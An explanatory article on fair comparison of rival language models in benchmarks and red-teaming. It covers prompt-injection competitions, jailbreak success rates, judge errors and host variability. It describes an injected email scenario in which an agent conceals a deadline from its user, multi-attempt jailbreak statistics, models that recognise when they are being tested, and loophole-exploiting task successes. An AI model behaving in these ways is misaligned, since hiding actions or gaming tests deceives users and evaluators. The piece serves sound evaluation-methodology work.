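# Testing rival AI models with equal rigour: parity between developers in benchmarks and red-teaming

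## What it means to test rival models equally

Large language models are programs that learn from vast amounts of text to answer questions, write code and, increasingly, operate other software on a person's behalf. Their developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, publish test results with nearly every release, and outside testers publish more. Many of these results compare models, claiming for example that one company's model repairs more software bugs than a rival's, or that fewer attacks succeed against it. Such a claim holds only if the tester worked equally hard on both models. Parity means testing rivals with equal rigour, so that a difference in results reflects the models and not the testing.

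Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of test. One is the benchmark, a fixed set of tasks, such as a few hundred science questions, with a rule for scoring the answers. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, so some testers use a held-out benchmark, whose questions are kept private. The US standards agency NIST announced a voluntary programme of this sort in 2026, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*.

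Red-teaming is the deliberate attempt to make a system behave in ways it should not. The target is whatever the tester attacks or measures, including its settings and safeguards. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) draw on their work in Microsoft's red team to distinguish red-teaming from benchmarking. They argue that a benchmark measures harms that somebody has already defined, while a red team also looks for new ones. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) points out that the distinction is less clear in practice. Automated red-teaming pairs an attacking model with a judge, the person, program or model that decides whether an answer counts as a success or a failure. The tester runs the pair over a list of harmful goals to get an attack success rate, the share of goals for which the judge decides that an attack worked.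 This rate closely resembles a benchmark score, and the judge's mistakes affect it.

Developers run both kinds of test on their own models. Government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, part of NIST) also run them, as do non-profits such as METR and security companies such as Gray Swan. The results have a varied readership, few of whom can rerun a test. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* mentions business decision-makers, procurement specialists and the engineers who build models into other products. Apollo Research (2026), itself a testing organisation, adds governments that buy AI for high-stakes work and regulators applying the EU's AI Act or California's Senate Bill 53.

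### One test from start to finish

Gray Swan ran a public red-teaming competition, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), that shows how many decisions go into a ranking. The attack hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads while working for a user, such as an email or a web page. In one scenario, a user asks for urgent emails, and the attacker wants the agent to mark a contract deadline as read and not tell the user. Over three weeks, 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models from nine developers, and 8,648 attempts succeeded. The success rate was 0.5% against Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 8.5% against Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. These models date from 2025, and the competition has since held further rounds, through August 2026 according to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) from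 the developer Reflection.

Two models in such a test can receive different treatment at seven points: access, settings, harness, attack effort, coverage, judge and reporting.

A tester first needs access to each model. A host is the company or machine that runs a model and answers requests to it, and it need not be the developer. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so several hosts may offer the same one. Nine governments and the European Union warn in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Best Practice* (2026) that hosts may serve the same model with materially different capabilities. Rival models may also be available for different periods. In Gray Swan's competition, Meta's SecAlign 70B was unavailable for part of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 was included only in the second of the two main waves.

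The tester also chooses settings, such as whether a model writes out intermediate reasoning before it answers. Many models can do this, but the organisers switched it off out of fairness to those that cannot, except in Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2, from the Chinese developer Moonshot. The only evidence on whether these exceptions affected the results is a later rerun of successful attacks on Kimi K2, in which 30% worked again with reasoning on and 35% with it off. If reasoning also helps other models resist attacks, which nobody has shown here, Gemini came last despite an advantage.

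The harness, also called a scaffold, is the software that gives a model prompts, tools and turns during a test. The research organisation Epoch AI found that changing it can shift a benchmark score by more than ten percentage points, according to The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Gray Swan's participants attacked every model inside the same prepared conversations. The agents resisted best in the coding scenarios, which Dziemian and colleagues suspect looked more like the data developers use in safety training. That resemblance may not be equally close for all nine developers.

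Attack effort was uneven because participants could switch freely between models. They made 19,600 attempts on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 12,000 on Claude Opus 4.5. But the organisers hid the models' names, which kept participants from concentrating on a famous one, and most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers. Successes also rose roughly in line with attempts, and the ranking stayed largely stable throughout. This is decent evidence that the large gaps between models are real, but weaker evidence for the small ones, because a few skilled participants had an outsized influence on the results.

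One way to remove the unevenness is to run the same attacks against every model. The researchers did this with 2,679 attacks that had already worked on at least one model. The attacks now succeeded against Gemini 45% of the time, and two other models did worse, Alibaba's Qwen3 VL at 53% and Amazon's Nova 1 Premier at 51%. But a fixed set has its own bias, and this one consisted mostly of attacks that had worked on the weaker models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL worked on Claude Opus 4.5, while the 44 that had worked on Opus worked on every other model between 44% and 81% of the time. A different mix of attacks would have produced different gaps between the models.

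Coverage is the set of risks, languages, tools and attack types on which a tester tries a model. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) describes it as the main aim of red-teaming, a view of the whole "harm surface". Three of the 13 models cannot process images, so they were not tested on the scenarios in which an agent operates a computer screen, which left them with 29 scenarios instead of 37. Gemini did worst on those screen scenarios, where 16.2% of attacks on it succeeded. Its overall figure and DeepSeek's are therefore averages over different tests. Without the screen scenarios, Gemini would still rank last, but by a much smaller margin.

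All models faced the same judges, which is the easy part of parity, but the scoring rule still affected the result. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent both took the harmful action and hid it from the user in its final reply. An agent that took the action but disclosed it counted as having resisted. Gemini took the harmful action about 16% of the time and the most robust models 1% to 3%, so the concealment requirement widened the gap. Grading can change capability results just as much. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that METR first estimated GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours, then cut the figure to about 6 after human reviewers threw out successes that exploited loopholes. A rival with the same initial results would have kept the 13-hour estimate if nobody had reviewed its transcripts.

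The last issue is reporting. The competition's headline number is the share of attempts that succeeded, which was 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5. But at least one attack worked against Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios (35%), and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. Both counts are accurate, but 35% sounds much worse than 0.5%, and the count by scenario depends heavily on how long people keep trying. Readers should also know that developers helped sponsor the competition and that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta co-wrote the paper.

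In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) examined about 100,000 published results and found that 96.5% of the model and benchmark combinations lacked at least one basic detail needed to repeat the test, such as the maximum length of an answer. Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the combinations. Where several organisations had reported on the same measure, their scores differed by more than the paper's 5% threshold about half the time.

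### Identical treatment and equal elicitation

Testing rival models equally can mean identical treatment, where every model gets the same prompts, harness and budget, or equal elicitation, where each model gets the setup that suits it best. Elicitation is the effort a tester spends on getting a model to show what it can or will do.

In an invented example, a tester gives two models, Alder and Birch, the same 100 programming tasks in the same harness. The harness expects commands in a format that was common in Alder's training data but rare in Birch's. Alder solves 60 tasks and Birch solves 45, and the logs show that 20 of Birch's failures were garbled commands. Although the models were treated identically, nobody can tell from the 15-point gap which one programs better. The tester then decides to give each model its best setup. Her team knows Birch well and spends three weeks on its harness,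 raising its score to 70. They spend an afternoon on Alder's, and it scores 62. Birch now leads, but outsiders can't tell how much of its lead comes from the three weeks of work.

Testers disagree about whether to tune the setup for each model. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive maintain a public collection of more than 70 tests and chose to run models without any tuning, for consistency (*Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, 2025). They concede that this only looks like the fairest option, since a standard prompt may happen to suit some models better than others. But tuning for each model has no natural stopping point, because there are too many possible setups for anyone to try them all.

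The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says grading should always be the same for every model. Prompts and settings should also be the same if the tester wants to know how models respond to a given prompt, but not necessarily if the tester wants to know what each can do at its best. OpenAI similarly distinguishes a "controlled comparison", with fixed tasks, scoring and budget, from a test of capability under strong elicitation, and wants reports to state which one they contain. That seems right, and it would settle a fair number of arguments about rankings. OpenAI also suggests its own coding harness, Codex CLI, as a possible shared harness for comparing systems. The code is open, but the harness's neutrality is doubtful because one of the competitors built it.

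A tester could also equalise the effort and let the setups differ, giving each model the same staff hours, number of configurations tried, and token budget (the amount of text a model may read and write during one task). It would help to follow the network's advice on tuning, which is to adjust prompts on one part of the questions, report results on another, and record every setting tried and dropped. If Birch's tester had kept such a record, it would at least show the three weeks.

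Giving every model the same token budget can disadvantage those that reason at length, because they use it up sooner. The size of the budget also matters, since models may rank differently at different budgets. According to OpenAI, when the UK AI Security Institute raised the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens in simulated cyberattacks, performance improved by up to 59% and was still climbing.

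For red-teaming, equal elicitation means looking for the best attack on each model, which takes a lot of effort when the model is robust. Testers have less official guidance here because the network's document does not cover red-teaming.

### Model and product

Most people use a model only through a product, which adds instructions, tools and often external safeguards, meaning filters and monitors outside the model that block or reroute requests. Bullwinkel and colleagues separate "models" from "systems" for this reason. An attack that works on a model alone may fail against the product, and a red team that tests only the model will miss weaknesses in the software around it.

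Either the product or the bare model can be a fair target. A company choosing a chatbot for its staff needs to know about the product, while one building its own application on a model needs to know what the model does without someone else's filters. It is a mistake to compare one developer's product with another's bare model and attribute the difference to training. Gray Swan's competition tested models in simulated workplaces. A later Gray Swan contest, which the *Beam Model Technical Report* describes, targets agents in the harnesses that customers use, so its results will not be directly comparable with the earlier ones.

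Capability tests and red-teaming also need different safeguard settings. A model may refuse some of the tasks in a capability test if its safeguards are on, which lowers its score. Red-teaming a product with its safeguards off makes it look easier to break than it is.

Equal testing also requires equal effort. A model looks safer if attackers spend an afternoon on it rather than a month, and less capable if it is tested in a poor harness. A developer could therefore make its own model look better than a rival's without falsifying any results, by attacking its own model lightly and eliciting its capabilities well, then doing the reverse to the rival. For dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, weak elicitation makes a model look safe because it makes the model look incapable. Incapacity can also look like robustness in red-teaming. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that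 a small model may resist an attack written in code because it cannot read the code.

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) write in *International AI Safety Report 2026* that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, so dangerous capabilities could go unnoticed before release. If one of two rival models does this more often, testing both under identical conditions will not make the comparison fair. Harder testing is also not always better, because red-teamers with far more time and computing power than any plausible criminal will make a risk look worse than it is.

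## When attack success rates can be compared: a 2026 study by Microsoft researchers

Suppose attacks succeed 40% of the time against one developer's model and 65% of the time against a rival's. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Alexandra Chouldechova, A. Feder Cooper and four colleagues at Microsoft argue that figures like these support a conclusion about safety only if both stand for quantities worth comparing and the test measures those quantities accurately. They reread widely cited papers on jailbreaking (getting a model to comply with a harmful request it should refuse) and found comparisons that fail on each count. Many of those papers compare attack methods on one model, but the reasoning also applies to rival models facing the same attack.

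### What an attack success rate estimates

The researchers use an example from medicine. In a trial, 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, compared with 40% on the standard treatment. Doctors care less about the survival rate among these patients than about the rate among everyone who might take the drug later, which nobody can observe yet. Statisticians call that second rate the estimand, and the trial's figure an estimate of it. Enrolling more patients makes the estimate more precise, but it would not make it sensible to compare three-year survival on one drug with two-year survival on the other, because those are different estimands.

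An attack success rate is also an estimate. A tester tries a few hundred harmful requests to learn how the model would handle the much larger set that attackers might send. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to use a three-part threat model to define what they are estimating. The success criteria define which answers an ideal expert would judge harmful. The distribution of goals describes what attackers want and how often they want it. The conditions cover attackers' knowledge, resources and constraints.

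The target model's settings also need to be held constant. Cisco tested xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with attacks over several turns of conversation, and 88.3% of them succeeded. With reasoning mode switched on, the rate fell to 43.5%, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. A ranking that lists only the model's name could place it very differently depending on which setting was tested.

A comparison has to meet two requirements. Conceptual coherence means that the estimands are worth comparing for the claim in question. Three-year and two-year survival, for example, do not meet this requirement. Measurement validity means that the test measures the estimand it is meant to. A test can be precisely defined and still not be useful. The researchers imagine one that counts an answer as undesirable if it contains the word "hibiscus". Anyone could apply that rule without error, but the result would have nothing to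 do with safety.

Using identical procedures can make a test less valid. A tester checking a system for toxic speech in Canada needs one definition of toxicity, but different procedures for English and French.

### One try or many

The paper's main example of incoherence is a 2023 study in which Yangsibo Huang and colleagues compared their own jailbreaking method, Generation Exploitation, with an existing one called GCG on Meta's Llama 2 13B Chat. They reported success rates of 89% for Generation Exploitation and 31% for GCG. But for each harmful request they drew 392 answers with their own method, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring program passed the one that looked most harmful to the judge. GCG got one answer per request. In effect, the 89% estimates how often at least one of 392 answers is harmful, while the 31% estimates how often a single answer is.

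If each try succeeds with probability p, and the tries are independent, the chance that all K of them fail is (1 − p)^K. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^K

If each try has a 2% chance of success, at least one of ten tries will succeed 18% of the time, and at least one of 100 will succeed 87% of the time. Even with a 1% chance per try, at least one of 392 tries would succeed 98% of the time, so a very weak method can look highly effective.

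To find out how much of the 89% came from repetition, Chouldechova and colleagues reran a version of the experiment with 100 harmful requests and 49 answers per request under every setting. On the 13B model, the success rate for a single answer stayed at about 20% under nearly all settings, while the rate for the best of 49 rose as the settings made the answers more random. Randomness made some requests less likely to succeed, but it gave a small chance to others that had practically none before, and a small chance often produces at least one success in 49 tries.

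The Microsoft researchers also checked whether elaborate jailbreaks work better than repeating a plain harmful request. An earlier study by Chu and colleagues had tested 17 jailbreaks with about 50 tries each, and compared them with a baseline of plain harmful requests with one try each. On Llama 2 7B Chat, the baseline success rate was 31% and the best jailbreak's was 88%. When the Microsoft researchers gave the plain requests 50 tries too, 83% of them succeeded, a higher rate than most of the jailbreaks had reached. They used a different judge from Chu's, so the gap between 83% and 88% means little, but the rise from 31% to 83% is too large for the change of judge to explain.

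Comparisons of current models need the same care. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results for prompt injection, the kind of attack used in Gray Swan's competition. Attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 5 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% within 15 attempts. Against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, they succeeded 20.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The success rate against Sol was therefore ten times as high with equal attempts, but it would appear a hundred times as high if compared with the one-attempt rate for Opus 5.

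Readers often cannot match developers' published results by number of attempts. VentureBeat compared the safety documents that developers had published by late May 2026 and found that Anthropic gave prompt-injection results for 1, 10 and 100 attempts, OpenAI gave a single score, and Google gave none.

The formula is poor at predicting the success rate for one number of attempts from the rate for another. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates against that older model of 4.7% with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts 38% with ten attempts and 99% with 100. This is probably because attackers achieve some goals quickly but fail at others however long they keep trying.

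Such differences can reverse a ranking. In another example with the invented models Alder and Birch, each is tested on 100 harmful goals. Against Alder, every goal has a 2% chance of success per try. Against Birch, ten goals have a 30% chance per try and the other 90 never succeed.

| Tries per goal | Goals achieved against Alder | Goals achieved against Birch |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 3% |
| 10 | 18% | 10% |
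| 100 | 87% | 10% |

Alder looks safer after one attempt and Birch after ten. Both rankings are correct, and which one a buyer should use depends on how persistent the attackers will be. The number of attempts therefore belongs in the threat model. Results for each goal would also help, because they show how difficulty varies between goals. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) describes a way to estimate success over many attempts from a few attempts at each goal.

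Testers also differ in what they count. Zou, in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, describes the same red-teaming contest as having a 100% attack success rate and one violation every 25 chats (4%). *The Great Pretender* (2026) discusses a stricter measure that counts a goal as achieved only if every attempt at it succeeds, so more attempts lower the rate. If each attempt has a 90% chance of success, at least one of ten will almost certainly succeed, but all ten will succeed only 35% of the time.

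Raw totals of successful attacks are even less comparable than success rates. On a leaderboard that Gray Swan published with the UK AI Security Institute, participants broke Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning on, 1,613 times and OpenAI's o3 349 times. But they had held about 110,000 chats with Claude and 14,000 with o3, so Claude had the lower rate of successful attacks per chat, at 1.47% against 2.50% for o3.

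This wouldn't matter much if every publication stated its counting rule, but Chouldechova and colleagues found that papers often define the attack success rate ambiguously and that the published code often leaves out the calculation. Two papers they cite use the label "Top-1" differently. In one, a request counts as successful if any version of the attack works on it; in the other, the label refers to the single version that works best across all requests. Readers usually can't correct for this difference unless the testers logged their results in great detail.

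### Requests that break no rule

Even when the number of attempts is matched, a test may measure the wrong thing if its requests aren't harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to break the usage policies of large AI companies, ten for each of 16 categories. When first asked plainly, models complied with 31% to 52% of the requests overall and 80% to 94% in some categories. Either the models were very unsafe or something was wrong with the requests.

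Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and concluded that many were harmless. One in the adult content category is for tips on using adult dating apps, and another is about how paid adult websites structure their subscriptions. Answering either would not violate the policies on any reasonable reading, but the test counts an answer as a successful attack.

The Microsoft researchers checked each of the ten political requests against the version of OpenAI's policy that was probably in force when Chu's team did its work. They judged that complying would clearly break the policy for one request, would be borderline for seven and would clearly be allowed for two. Most of the requests ask whether the model can do something, and do not give it enough detail to do it. Asked whether it could generate campaign materials for various demographic groups, Llama 3 replied that it could and asked for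 more information. It refused the one request that would have been a clear violation. The classification is the researchers' own, and someone with a stricter view of what it means to "facilitate" campaigning would count a few more requests as violations, but only a very strict view would count them all.

Companies' policies differ, and OpenAI has changed its own several times since Chu's study. If a tester builds the list from one company's rules, a competitor that permits an activity on that list will look easier to attack, which is unfair as well as inaccurate. A tester may apply its own definition of harm to every company's models, provided it reports the result as performance against that definition, not as compliance with each company's own rules.

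The same doubt applies to claims that a model is weaker on one risk than on another. Nobody has matched the difficulty of the requests across categories, so the test on adult content may be much easier than the one on hate speech.

### When the judge makes different mistakes on each model

Using the same judge for every model is fair only if the judge makes the same mistakes on each.

Let a be the true attack success rate, the share of goals for which the attack really produced a harmful answer. The judge's true positive rate, or TPR, is the share of these real successes that it counts as successes. Its false positive rate, or FPR, is the share of failed attacks that it wrongly counts as successes. Real successes add TPR × a to the measured rate. Failed attacks make up the remaining 1 − a of the goals and add FPR × (1 − a). On average, the measured rate is therefore

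E(ASR) = TPR × a + FPR × (1 − a)

where E(ASR) is the expected attack success rate. The formula assumes one try per goal and a judge whose error rates for a given model do not vary from goal to goal.

In an example from the paper, two models have the same true rate of 0.5, and the judge classifies 80% of the answers from each correctly, but the measured rates are 0.46 and 0.60. The paper's figures imply a TPR of 0.76 and an FPR of 0.16 on the first model, and 0.90 and 0.30 on the second. With 100 goals, the judge catches 38 of the first model's 50 real failures and raises 8 false alarms, for a total of 46. On the second model, it catches 45 and raises 15 false alarms, for a total of 60. The judge's errors cause the entire 14-point gap, but its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem because it is 80% for both models.

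False alarms matter most when the models are robust. If attacks truly succeed 1% of the time, a judge with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 2% will report a success rate of about 2.9%, and more than two-thirds of those reported successes will be false. A small difference in false alarm rates between two robust models could easily outweigh the real difference between them.

Chouldechova and colleagues cite real cases, though on old models. Andriushchenko and colleagues noticed that two of their judges often mistook a particular kind of safe answer from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, which rarely happened with other models. In the same team's results, which of two Claude models appears more vulnerable depends on the judge. A rule-based judge found that their attack worked 24% of the time on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a ChatGPT judge put the rates at 64% for Haiku and 36% for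 Sonnet.

Rearranging the formula gives a correction:

a = (ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

In the example, the corrected rate is (0.46 − 0.16) / (0.76 − 0.16) = 0.5 for the first model and (0.60 − 0.30) / (0.90 − 0.30) = 0.5 for the second, so the gap between them disappears. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends this correction, which goes back to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen on estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test.

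The correction requires error rates, which people must measure by labelling a sample of answers. The sample must contain both real successes and failed attacks. A very robust model produces few successes, which makes the TPR hard to estimate. The labels must also be correct, and the TPR must be well above the FPR. If the two are nearly equal, the judge's verdict hardly depends on what the model did, and the correction divides by a number close to zero, which magnifies small errors.

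Each model also needs its own error rates. Labelling is expensive, and using one labelled sample for every model would reduce it, but this can make the comparison worse. In the example, applying the first model's error rates to the second would give (0.60 − 0.16) / 0.60, or 73%. The supposedly corrected gap would be 23 points, which is worse than the 14 points before correction.

The same thing happens with real data. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, compared Google's Gemma 3 12B with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 7B on biology questions with known answers. Fiedler measured correct answers rather than successful attacks, but the algebra is the same. Gemma was actually 4.8 points ahead. Scores from two judges each put Gemma about 12 points behind, and correcting them with shared error rates put it 22 or 33 points behind, depending on the judge. Using separate error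 rates removed the confident wrong answer but left a range of plausible values too wide to be useful. With one judge, the range ran from 64 points behind to 53 points ahead.

A different method, which relies more on the human labels when the judge is poor, found the right leader but overstated the lead at 13 to 15 points. On mathematics questions, where the two models were nearly equal, shared error rates still produced a false gap of 6 to 9 points, even though Fiedler could not detect a clear difference in the judges' quality between the models. He recommends that testers publish the judge's error rates for each model, with their uncertainty, and make a weaker claim when the judge is poor or its quality differs between models, which seems wiser than looking for a more sophisticated correction.

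*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) presents evidence from red-teaming, in an audit of four safety judges against human labels for 6,642 answers from four open-weight models. On a sample in which guessing would score 50%, one judge was right about 45% of Llama 3.1 8B's answers to plain harmful requests and about 58% of those from a larger Gemma model. The title overstates the problem somewhat. People labelled only answers that another judge had already flagged as harmful, which left out the obvious refusals that any judge would get right, so the judges would score higher over a whole test. The difference in accuracy between models is more worrying, because this kind of error distorts rankings. Adding more judges did not solve it, since on some goals nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

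The audit also links judge errors to the number of tries. If a tester counts a goal as achieved once the judge flags any answer, every further try is another chance for a false alarm. If a model never gives a harmful answer, but the judge wrongly flags 1% of its answers and these errors are independent, a test with 100 tries per goal will record success on 63% of the goals. In one comparison from the audit, the attack that relies on drawing very many answers ranked first on the raw figures but last after an adjustment for false alarms. A model tested with more tries than its rival will therefore show both more real failures and more false alarms. The audit advises testers to collect several flagged answers for each goal instead of stopping at the first.

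### Judges that favour their own answers, and judges that don't

A judge that comes from one of the competing developers may be a source of unequal error. Researchers call a model's tendency to favour its own answers self-preference. It is hard to measure because a strong model that picks its own answer may be right.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, dealt with this by comparing only answers of about equal quality. They had 20 models answer 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Two further models, GPT-5-Chat-Latest and Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored every answer out of ten, and the researchers treated answers within a quarter of a point as equal. Each of the 20 models then judged equal pairs that included its own answer. It judged each pair twice, once in each order, and a preference counted only if it chose its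 own answer both times. Because a model might also favour a certain style whoever wrote it, the researchers subtracted how often it consistently chose a designated answer in equal pairs written by other models.

LongCat-Flash-Chat, from the Chinese company Meituan, had the highest self-preference score, +0.307. It consistently chose its own answer in 74% of pairs, against a baseline of 43%. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the lowest score, −0.229, because it chose its own answer in only 19% of pairs, against a baseline of 42%. Eight models favoured their own answers, nine disfavoured them and three were close to neutral, so a judge does not always favour its own developer's model. Choosing a capable judge does not remove the bias either. Only three of the 20 could reliably recognise a much better answer and also showed little bias in either direction.

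The judges did not need to know who had written an answer to favour their own. Testers sometimes hide the models' names from the judge, as with the blinded Claude judge used when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, but a judge may still respond to a familiar style. Yang and colleagues instead made the judge choose the better answer on each of five qualities, such as accuracy and clarity, and took the majority. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average in four models that strongly favoured themselves.

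These results concern ordinary chat, and nobody asked the judges whether an answer was harmful. If self-preference carries over to safety tests, which is only a guess, a judge would presumably overlook more of the harms in its own answers, lowering its TPR and making the model look safer. The study also defines equal quality by the scores of two other models, which agreed with human experts about 80% of the time on deliberately difficult cases. It cannot fully distinguish a judge's preference for its own answers from a preference for those of sibling models, which matters to a developer that uses an older model to judge its new one. The scores for one Qwen model on the main types of task, 0.34 to 0.54, are hard to reconcile with its overall score of 0.12. The broad finding that some judges favour their own answers and others disfavour them is more reliable than any single score.

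### What a clean result can prove

Against a robust model, a test may end without a single successful attack. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, works out how much that is worth. If the true success rate is p, the chance of no successes in n independent tries is (1 − p)^n. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives approximately

p = 3/n

By the rule of three, a tester who sees no successes in n tries can say with 95% confidence that the true success rate is below about 3/n. AdvBench, a public benchmark, has 520 harmful requests, so no successes on it puts the limit at 0.57%, or one in 174. With 2,100 requests, the largest number among the eight test suites that Kaur examined, the limit is 0.14%. These limits are useful for common failures but give little assurance about rare and catastrophic ones. A model that fails once in 1,000 requests has a 59%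 chance of passing all 520 in AdvBench.

A developer can exploit this by attacking its own model fewer times than a rival's. Suppose both models fail on 0.2% of attempts, and the developer attacks its own model 100 times and the rival's 2,000 times. There is an 82% chance that its own model never fails, and a 98% chance that the rival's fails at least once. The developer can then report no successful attacks on its own model and, say, four on the rival's. But no successes in 100 attempts is compatible with a true failure rate of up to 3%, 15 times the rate measured for the rival.

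Equal samples can also be too small to distinguish two models. Kaur calculates that if one model fails on 1% of requests and another on 0.5%, a tester needs about 3,700 requests per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With the 520 requests in AdvBench, the chance is about 23%. Finding no difference in such a test does not show that the models are equally safe. Showing that requires a separate sample-size calculation.

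All these figures are valid only if the tries are independent. Benchmark writers often produce many requests from one template, and a model that refuses one variant will probably refuse the next. With ten variants per template and a modest correlation of 0.1 between them, 520 requests provide about as much information as 270 unrelated ones. Drawing several answers to the same request causes a similar problem. Anthropic once reported that Claude 2 gave a harmful response to four of 328 requests, with five answers drawn for each. Kaur points out that Anthropic did not publish the number of harmful answers, so nobody can calculate how often a user would have received one.

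Human attackers' attempts are even less independent, because people learn as they go. By Kaur's count, an expert who sends 100 messages, each informed by the reply to the last, has run one trial. Willison (2026) discusses an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 that withstood 6,000 attempts to make it misbehave through email. By the rule of three, its failure rate would be below 0.05%, but only if the attempts were independent and resembled those of future attackers. Willison takes the result as a sign that developers' training against such attacks is working, but he still advises against using such a system where one successful attack could do irreversible damage.

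A campaign by skilled attackers can still be much more informative than a long benchmark if it tends to succeed against unsafe models and fail against safe ones. Kaur illustrates this with made-up rates, supposing that a campaign breaks 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. One failed campaign then provides as much evidence as about 4,400 benchmark requests without a failure, when the benchmark is used to determine whether a model fails once in 1,000 requests or once in 2,000. A campaign that breaks safe and unsafe models equally often doesn't help testers tell them apart, however high its success rate. Testers can check part of this by running the same procedure on a model they know to be unsafe. Few developers publish that result, and without it outsiders cannot tell whether an attack failed because the model was robust or because the attack was weak.

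Many red-teamers would reply that they are not trying to measure anything, only to find new failures that the developer can fix. Chouldechova and colleagues agree, and exempt such work from their requirements. One reproducible failure proves that a model can behave in a certain way, however rarely, but finding no failures doesn't prove that it can't. Red-teamers with this aim have good reason to change tactics partway through and to spend all week on whichever model seems most likely to fail. But comparing the number of failures they find in each model can mislead. If a developer's staff publish ten failures of a rival's model and two of their own model, the difference may reflect only where they spent their time.

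## The same model in different test software and on different hosts

Testers can measure how much a score depends on the test setup by running the same model with different test software or on different hosts. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* reports that switching the harness on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bugs from open-source Python projects, changed GPT-5's score by up to 11 percentage points and that of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking by up to 15. Switching the host made a bigger difference on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level multiple-choice science questions. GLM-4.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Zhipu, scored about 80% on the best of 15 hosts and below 40% on the worst, according to The Decoder's reading of Epoch AI's chart.

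Some changes hardly affected scores. The common programs for running GPQA Diamond word their instructions differently and set different temperatures, which control how random a model's answers are. When Epoch AI tried several combinations of instructions and temperature on OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%. That range could be chance, because a score of 77% on 198 questions has a margin of error of about six points either way.

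### What goes wrong on a host

Epoch AI ran the questions four times on each host and averaged the scores. It retried a failed request up to three times, then marked the question wrong. Several hosts rejected requests that exceeded a rate limit, which accounts for part of the gap between 80% and 40%. For its public leaderboard, by contrast, Epoch AI normally makes sure that no errors remain before it reports a result.

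Other faults are harder to notice because the host returns something that looks like an answer. Some hosts returned responses that were empty or cut off well before the length limit. Others enforced a lower limit than they advertised, even when the tester asked for more. When a reasoning model's response is cut off early, it often contains no answer, and the scoring program marks it wrong. gpt-oss-120B needs a limit above 32,000 tokens (word fragments) for GPQA Diamond, and Epoch AI dropped the hosts that could not provide one.

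Results can also depend on how requests reach the host. Epoch AI reached many hosts through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to other companies' machines and donated the credits for these runs. OpenRouter did not pass the reasoning-effort setting correctly to Amazon Bedrock, so gpt-oss-120B performed the same there at all three levels of effort. GLM-4.6 scored about 80% on the host Fireworks when Epoch AI contacted it directly, but requests to Fireworks through OpenRouter ran into rate limits and cut-off answers. A tester who reports only the host's name would miss that difference.

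Hosts also make deliberate choices that affect quality. *Token Arena* (2026) compares 19 services offering gpt-oss-120B and finds accuracy between 41.5% and 51.0% on AIME 2025, a set of competition mathematics problems. It attributes the gap to "Turbo" versions, which store the model's numbers at lower precision. The range is much smaller than the one Epoch AI found for GLM-4.6. One likely reason is that GLM-4.6 was new. Epoch AI found that hosts serve new models noticeably worse than established ones, and testers are under most pressure to publish in the first weeks after a model's release.

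These faults affect open-weight models more than closed ones. The developer of a closed model usually serves it on its own machines or through a few partners and has good reason to configure it properly, whereas the developer of an open-weight model has little control over how other hosts run it. Since most of these faults lower scores, a careless tester will tend to underrate open-weight models.

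In *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"*, Moonshot traces many of the odd scores that users reported for Kimi K2 Thinking to wrong settings, and says it then found widespread differences between its own service and other hosts. Moonshot has an obvious interest in saying so, but it has also published a kit for checking hosts. The kit first checks that a host applies the right settings, then runs tests chosen to expose particular faults. Long mathematics answers, for example, reveal losses from low precision that don't show up in short ones. The full check takes about 15 hours on two eight-processor servers. Moonshot also fixed the temperature on its own service at 1.0 whenever the model reasons, so a tester who wants to run every rival at some other temperature cannot include Kimi on that service.

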